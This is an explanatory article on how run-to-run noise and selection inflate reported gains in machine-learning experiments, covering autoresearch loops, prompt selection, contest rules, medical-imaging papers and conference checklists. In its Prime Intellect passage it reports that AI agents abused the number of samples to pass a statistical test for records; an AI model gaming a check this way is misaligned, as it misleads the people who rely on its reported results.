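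Keeping a stored best score makes false acceptances rarer over time, because the score to beat keeps rising. If every edit were useless, a single search of 700 experiments would still keep about six of them and show a gain of about 3.1 standard deviations. freeCodeCamp (2026) reports that about 700 autoresearch experiments produced about 20 kept changes. That is well above six, which suggests that some of the changes were real improvements, though it doesn't show which ones. This comparison assumes a single search. Seven separate sessions of 100 experiments, each with a newly measured baseline, would produce about 29 kept changes by luck alone.

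The share of false gains probably grows as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed logs from an agent that optimises machine-learning code. In the first two iterations, 70% of its edits improved the score, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth iteration on, 43% did, by 0.3% on average. Real gains shrink during a search but run-to-run noise doesn't, so late improvements need more runs than early ones, rather than one run each.

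The final result of a search needs repeating too. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that learns to spot faked medical images over 20 rounds of self-improvement. Its best configuration scored 87.0 in one trial but averaged only 79.3 over three seeds, about the same as a control without learning. That average still includes the 87.0 that made the configuration stand out. The two new seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5, so their average of 75.5 is a better estimate, though a rough one because it comes from only two runs.

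Judging the search method itself requires running the whole search several times. The blog post *research loops* ran each autoresearch-style agent ten times and compared it with a policy that changed settings at random. Some agents beat the random policy, but one, based on gpt-5.3-codex, did worse.

### Prompts that improve only on their own test

Hu and Tang studied the rule of keeping whatever scores better in detail, but their loops select prompts, the written instructions for a language model, and don't train any networks. The luck in their scores comes from the choice of test questions, not the training seed.

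In Hu and Tang's main study, models from the Qwen family rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 generations. Each generation produced four new versions, which were scored on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, kept the best version if it beat the current one by any margin. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 other questions. They wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and used eight seeds per condition.

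With 16 selection questions, the final score in the loop was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The score in the loop can rise even when there is no real improvement. In a later test, a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection questions, the score in the loop rose 12.5 points for classifying questions and 14.1 points for sorting bank customers' messages, but the true changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

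A stricter acceptance rule seems the obvious cure, but none of those tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions:

- A rule calibrated on pilot runs, which estimated each rewrite's true gain, ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average.
- Choosing the best version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below.
- McNemar's test at the 5% level ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below for the two models on question classification.

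The first two differences are small enough to be chance. The third is large, probably because the test is too strict for 16 questions. To pass, a rewrite has to correct at least five answers without spoiling any, or correct more if it spoils some. The first rewrite of a poor instruction often helped a lot, and the test would reject many of those. Later rewrites mostly did harm, but greedy acceptance already gave some protection against them, because the current version's lucky score was hard to beat.

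These results don't show that strict rules are useless for selecting trained networks, because a prompt can be rescored with little compute and stays the same, while a retrained network doesn't keep the gains its earlier run got by chance. It is probably also true for networks that a better acceptance rule cannot supply information that a small test set lacks. Larger sets made the reported score more accurate in every setting, but they improved the real result only in some.

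### Four remedies and what they cost

One way to test the best of many variants is to screen each with one run, then train the winner and the baseline again with new seeds and compare only the new runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain requires 17 new runs each of the winner and the baseline. Screening 16 variants and the baseline adds 17 runs, for a total of 51.

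Screening is the weak point. If one of the 16 variants is truly half a point better than the rest, comparing single runs will rank it first only about a quarter of the time. Screening each variant with three runs raises that to about half but adds 32 runs. Another option is to take the top three or four variants to the second round.

**Cases never used for selection.** A search that compares hundreds of variants on the same 500 photographs favours variants that happen to suit those photographs, and only new cases can reveal this bias. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the search loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. A team with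 a small dataset would have to keep those cases out of its training data.

**Correction for the number of variants.** If a team tests 16 useless variants at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each variant needs a p-value of at most 0.05/16, or about 0.3%. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Holm's version is slightly more lenient because it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

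The stricter threshold raises the requirement from 17 to about 31 runs per recipe, or about 530 runs for all 16 variants and the baseline. That is ten times as many as the two-stage plan needs, but it gives every variant a proper test. A permutation test with five runs per recipe can't meet this threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.8%. The two-stage plan needs no correction for a single finalist, since it makes only one comparison on the new runs. Under either plan, the count of variants has to include those the team abandoned.

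**Shrinking the measured gain.** When new runs are out of reach, the team can at least discount the winner's lead over the average variant. The factor to multiply it by is

s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true effects and e is the run-to-run standard deviation. If s is 0.3 points and e is 0.5, the factor is 0.26. The best of 16 variants will score about 1.03 points above the average variant, and about 0.27 points of that is real.

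Shrinkage needs no extra training but depends on a good estimate of s. The team can subtract the run-to-run variance from the variance of the variants' scores, here 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. With only 16 variants, the 0.34 is uncertain by about 0.12, so the true difference could be zero. Shrinkage also does not remove any error that all the variants share, such as a lucky baseline. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, it removed most of the bias on average, but in individual settings the remaining error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

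### Competitions that ask for evidence

Public contests have had to deal with selection because they reward the best score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a language model with 124 million weights on eight graphics processors, and the fastest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, wins. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, requires entrants to submit enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that their recipe's average loss is 3.28 or lower, so one lucky run doesn't qualify. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes by early 2025, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes an entry that cut it by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

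The rule tests the loss but doesn't adjust for the number of attempts. The 81.2-second entry followed dozens of failed experiments, which is normal for research. If a recipe falls just short of the target, one in 100 batches of its logs will still pass, and the chance of at least one false pass among 100 such recipes is 63%. Zanolini and Le also point out that entrants choose how many runs to make and which logs to post.

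For Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company tightened the rules because earlier agents had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change and get an average loss below 3.27859. The company put the chance of passing by luck at about one in 1,000 per claim, which implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.0013. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass the stricter test.

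The more successful agents tried an idea once, repeated borderline results on three seeds, and used eight seeds only when their own estimate of the noise justified it. They also removed older changes from the recipe to check that each one still helped. In the earlier experiment, a thorough round of this pruning and retuning had improved the record by about 20 steps, because some of the changes the agent had kept were making results worse.

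OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest asked entrants to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes within ten minutes on eight graphics processors. A new record had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats and show that gain at p < 0.01. A minimum gain makes it much harder for a useless change to pass, but it also excludes real improvements smaller than 0.005 nats. OpenAI reports in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that it received more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks and reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard itself. Rerunning entries means the results don't depend on logs the entrants chose, but the organiser has to pay for the runs.

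Zanolini and Le prove that, with independent bell-curve noise, any scheme that pays for real improvements and never takes money back will also pay something, on average, for useless changes. They suggest charging a fee for each submission, at least as large as the average amount it would earn by luck, and basing the prize on fresh runs. This works only if the organiser knows how noisy the entries are, and an entrant's own code affects that noise.

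## Judging a published comparison

Contest organisers can rerun an entry, but a reader or reviewer usually has only the paper. Six questions, in this order, settle most cases:

1. How many runs did each recipe get, and what changed between them?
2. What do the error bars cover?
3. How many test cases were there?
4. How many variants did the authors try?
5. Did the baseline get as much tuning as the new method?
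6. Is the gap larger than the noise that such a design leaves?

If a paper doesn't answer one of these questions, the safest assumption is a weak but common practice, such as a single run or a baseline with copied settings.

### Runs and error bars

Even several seeds per recipe may support only a narrow claim. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece, surveyed 85 language-processing articles and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. Some articles used a single fixed seed, and others compared methods by varying only the seed, which supports a claim about one data split and one set of settings but not about the methods in general.

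The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the gap it is meant to detect. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) cites a 2023 proposal for at least 25 runs. By the planning formula, 25 runs per recipe give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, but the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.25 standard deviations takes about 250 runs per recipe.

Error bars are useful only if the authors define them. Suppose a paper gives 90.0 ± 0.3 for A and 91.0 ± 0.3 for B, each over three runs, without explaining the ±:

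| Meaning of ± 0.3 | Standard deviation of single runs (points) | p-value for the gap, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.12 | 0.0005 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Standard error | 0.52 | 0.08 |

If a paper doesn't define its error bars, the same printed numbers could be overwhelming evidence or miss the 5% significance level. A cautious reader assumes the bars are standard errors.

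Error bars may also measure something other than variation from the test set or from retraining. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 347 medical-imaging papers and found that more than half gave no measure of uncertainty. Most of the others gave a standard deviation, but only five segmentation papers and no classification paper calculated it on an independent test set. The rest calculated it across cross-validation folds or different training configurations, or did not make the method clear.

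### Test cases, variants and the baseline

Without usable error bars, a reader can still estimate the noise from the accuracy and the size of the test set. For a calibrated two-class recipe, the test-set rule means that, in numbers of right answers,

typical difference between two runs of one recipe ≈ √(number of errors)

With more than two classes, this is the upper limit for the part of the noise that comes from independent errors. At a 10% error rate it gives:

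| Test images | Errors | Typical difference (images) | Typical difference (points) | How often two runs differ by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 7 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 20 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.3 | 0.2% |

The number of variants tried matters because authors usually publish the best one. Under this rule, a single run on 500 images has a standard deviation of about one point. If authors try four versions of B and none of them helps, the best should still score about one standard deviation above average, giving it a one-point lead.

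Authors rarely count their attempts, but a paper may contain clues, such as the settings the authors tried, the ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time), and the computing time. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper. If the reported runs add up to 200 GPU hours and the project took 2,000, nine tenths of the computing went into runs the paper doesn't report.

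The best way to check a paper's baseline is to compare it with results from other groups. If they report 91.5% for recipe A on the same test set, a baseline of 90.0% is weak, and B's 91.0% is no improvement. A baseline score copied from an old paper is also suspect, because B may benefit from newer augmentation or longer training that A never had.

### 90.0 against 91.0

The first example, with one run of each recipe and 500 photographs, fails the last question. B's lead is five photographs, but two runs of the same recipe typically differ by about seven, so a gap at least this large, in either direction, arises by chance about half the time.

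The result still slightly favors B. For a reader with no earlier opinion about the two recipes, the odds that B is better on those photographs are about three to one. That may be enough to justify repeating the experiment, but not adopting B. Using the smaller standard deviation of 0.55 points from the five runs of recipe A would raise the odds to about nine to one, but a reader who has only the two scores doesn't know that standard deviation.

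With 4,000 photographs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to half a point. A one-point gap is then two standard deviations, and a gap at least that large arises by chance about one time in 20. This assumes that retraining hardly changes a network's true accuracy, as in Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs. If true accuracy had a standard deviation of one point between runs, a gap of at least one point would again appear about half the time on 4,000 photographs, and almost as often on a million.

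### Medical-imaging papers from one conference

Published comparisons as weak as this example are common. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed every paper among the 730 accepted by the MICCAI conference in 2023 whose main task was classification or segmentation (outlining a structure such as an organ or tumour in a scan). Two researchers read each paper independently, and two others settled disagreements. Segmentation papers usually report the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1.

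| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median gap between the two best methods | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Papers with enough detail to estimate the risk of a false claim | 43 | 131 |
| Of these, risk above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Of these, risk above 30% | 58% | 25% |

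A "false claim" here means that the second-ranked method is really as good as the first or better. The widely quoted 86% is the share of the 43 classification papers whose risk of a false claim is above 5%, not the share whose ranking is wrong. If the estimates in the two risk rows are right, between about a fifth and two fifths of the classification papers have their top two methods in the wrong order, as do about 9% to 23% of the segmentation papers.

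Segmentation papers do better despite their smaller test sets because each image gets a graded score built from many pixels, whereas a classified image is scored only as right or wrong.

### How the risk estimate works

For two classifiers, the estimate takes four steps:

1. Take the two accuracies and the size of the test set from the paper.
2. Assume a value for the share of images that both methods get right, which Christodoulou and colleagues call model congruence. Papers almost never report it.
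3. Subtract to find how many images only the first method gets right and how many only the second does.
4. Treat every combination of true shares as equally plausible beforehand, update on these counts, and draw many random combinations from the result. The risk is the fraction of draws in which the second method is at least as good as the first.

Under the starting assumption in step 4, the risk is nearly equal to a one-sided p-value. So a 5% risk corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, which is more lenient than the usual standard.

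Step 2 has more influence on the result. Christodoulou and colleagues trained five architectures on 12 medical tasks and found a median congruence of 0.67. But two methods with accuracies of 91% and 90% must both be right on at least 81% of the images, so their congruence cannot be 0.67. In such cases the researchers used the nearest possible value, here 0.81. This assumes that the two methods never get the same image wrong. On 500 images, only the first method would be right on 50 and only the second on 45, which gives a risk of 30%.

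Real classifiers share many of their mistakes. In the earlier table of 500 photographs, the counts were 10 and 5, which gives a risk of 11%. If the two networks disagreed as often as two training runs of the same calibrated two-class recipe, the risk would be about 24%. All three values are above 5% but far apart.

The same adjustment applies whenever the two accuracies average more than 83.5%, so the method probably overstates the risk from the test set for accurate classifiers. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with congruences of 0.47 and 0.83 and reached the same conclusions. For the 91% and 90% pair, though, 0.83 still gives 28%, so this check doesn't cover the higher agreement that similar networks often have. The data on individual papers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 43 this affects.

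For segmentation the calculation is a paired t-test:

risk = T(−gap × √n / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B))

- T is the cumulative Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the probability of a value below the one in brackets.
- n is the number of test images.
- s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the Dice score across images, which the researchers had to estimate for many papers.
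- r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. They assumed 0.67, the median among 19 methods on ten public tasks.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) reproduced these results in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* and put the standard deviations at about 0.197. With that value, the risk for a gap of 0.01 is 31% on 62 images and about 6% on 620. Christodoulou and colleagues similarly concluded that a gain of 0.01 needs a test set ten times the median size for Dice, and at least eight times the median, or 4,000 images, for accuracy.

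### Adding the noise from retraining

The calculation treats both networks as fixed. It leaves out variation from retraining, as did the paired bootstrap that found differences between copies of one method, so the risk for a claim about training recipes may be higher.

Sanchez and colleagues extended the method to include retraining. They assumed that each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, and for segmentation they added the two variances to the squared standard error. This raises the risk for the median segmentation paper only from 31% to 34%, because a test set of 62 images is already so noisy. Retraining makes a bigger difference on large test sets. Even with unlimited test images, a gap of 0.01 would carry a risk of 24%, and reducing the risk to 5% would require a gap of 0.023. From their simulations, Sanchez and colleagues concluded that a difference must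 exceed three percentage points for readers to be confident in it.

That conclusion depends on the assumed 0.01, a middle value from studies that retrained medical-imaging networks. The measured spreads for single networks ran from 0.002 to 0.024:

| Task | Test cases | Standard deviation, single network | Standard deviation, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 97 | about 0.01 | not measured |
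| Outlining the prostate | 16 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Detecting prostate cancer | 157 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Detecting pancreatic cancer | 188 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Detecting lymph-node spread, 2D | 91 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Detecting lymph-node spread, 3D | 91 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

The detection rows measure the area under the ROC curve, a score for how well a network ranks sick patients above healthy ones, which Sanchez and colleagues used as a stand-in for accuracy. All the test sets are small. Borderline cases would add less to each spread on a larger test set, but the simulation keeps their contribution constant. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the risk for large test sets. Ensembles also varied less than single networks on every task with figures for both, so 0.01 is probably too high for many papers that report an ensemble.

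Two further problems affect the 86% and make published gains look better than they are. Some authors test many versions on one test set and publish the luckiest. Others let information from the test images leak into training, for example by normalising the whole dataset before splitting it. Christodoulou and colleagues discuss both as causes of false claims, but their formula corrects for neither. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain in both directions. It is much safer to conclude that a typical MICCAI test set is too small to establish a one-point gain, since that holds even with the counts of 10 and 5.

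### Published gains against benchmark noise

The problem also occurs outside medicine. Bouthillier and colleagues collected published accuracies on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, a film-review sentiment test, from a website that tracks results. They plotted the accuracies by year, from about 2012 to 2020, next to the standard deviation they had measured for each benchmark. Many individual gains were about as large as the noise. The plot marks which new records were probably significant improvements.

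"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" (Bouthillier et al., 2021) found that the average published gain on its benchmarks was about two standard deviations of run-to-run variation. Two single runs have to differ by 2.8 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. Two runs of the same recipe differ by two or more standard deviations about 16% of the time. The binomial formula, which matched the paper's measurements, gives a standard deviation of about 0.29 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 91% accuracy and 0.74 points on SST-2 at 95%. A gain between single runs would then have to reach about 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and two points on SST-2 to be significant.

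These thresholds are probably somewhat too strict, because papers that use the same official test set are scored on the same cases, and much of the luck in which cases were included cancels when their results are compared. Selection pushes toward making the thresholds too lenient, because a new record is the best of many attempts. Accuracy rose over the years in the plot by far more than the noise, so the overall progress isn't in doubt, but the results in many individual papers aren't enough to show that their own method contributed.

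In *On Reporting Robust and Trustworthy Conclusions from Model Comparison Studies*, Gundersen, Shamsaliei and colleagues (2023) ran leading models for time-series prediction and image classification many times to see how random initialisation affects the conclusions. They found that researchers can easily draw wrong conclusions from such experiments, and proposed measures for comparisons in which the absolute difference is small.

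### What conferences ask authors to report

Most large conferences now ask about some of this, with different degrees of force.

NeurIPS rejects 2026 submissions without review if they lack a completed checklist. Authors must state in the checklist whether they report error bars or significance tests for the experiments behind their main claims. Under the guidelines, they should name the sources of variation, such as the data split or the initial weights, and explain how they calculated the error bars. They must also say how they chose the settings. But they may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the instructions include the amount of computing required as an example.

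On the checklist for AAAI's 2026 artificial-intelligence conference (AAAI, 2025), authors state whether their paper gives the number of runs behind each result, a measure of variation, a suitable statistical test, the method for setting seeds, and the number and range of values they tried for each hyperparameter. For the 2027 conference, authors must upload a checklist that reviewers can see, and the reviewers' judgement of reproducibility counts towards the decision to accept a paper. A promise to release code later doesn't count as evidence of reproducibility.

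IJCAI, another general AI conference, makes its 2026 checklist optional. The checklist covers the range of settings tried but not error bars or the number of runs.

MICCAI's *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2026 tell reviewers to consider whether results come with a measure of uncertainty and whether the authors did a proper statistical analysis. The checklist that MICCAI (2023) presented at a tutorial already covered variation, baseline tuning and the significance of differences, yet few papers at that year's conference included a significance test.

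None of these lists sets a minimum number of runs. An author who trained each network once can truthfully answer "yes" to AAAI's question of whether the paper states the number of runs, so the reviewer has to decide whether that number is enough to support the claim.

Reviewers often can't demand more training. MICCAI tells them not to ask for a substantial expansion of the paper, because it has no way to ensure that authors carry out the changes. Reviewers can still ask for numbers the authors already have, such as the score of every run and the count of test cases that only one of the two methods got right. In the 500-photograph example, the risk of a false claim about the two networks is 30% or 11%, depending only on those counts.
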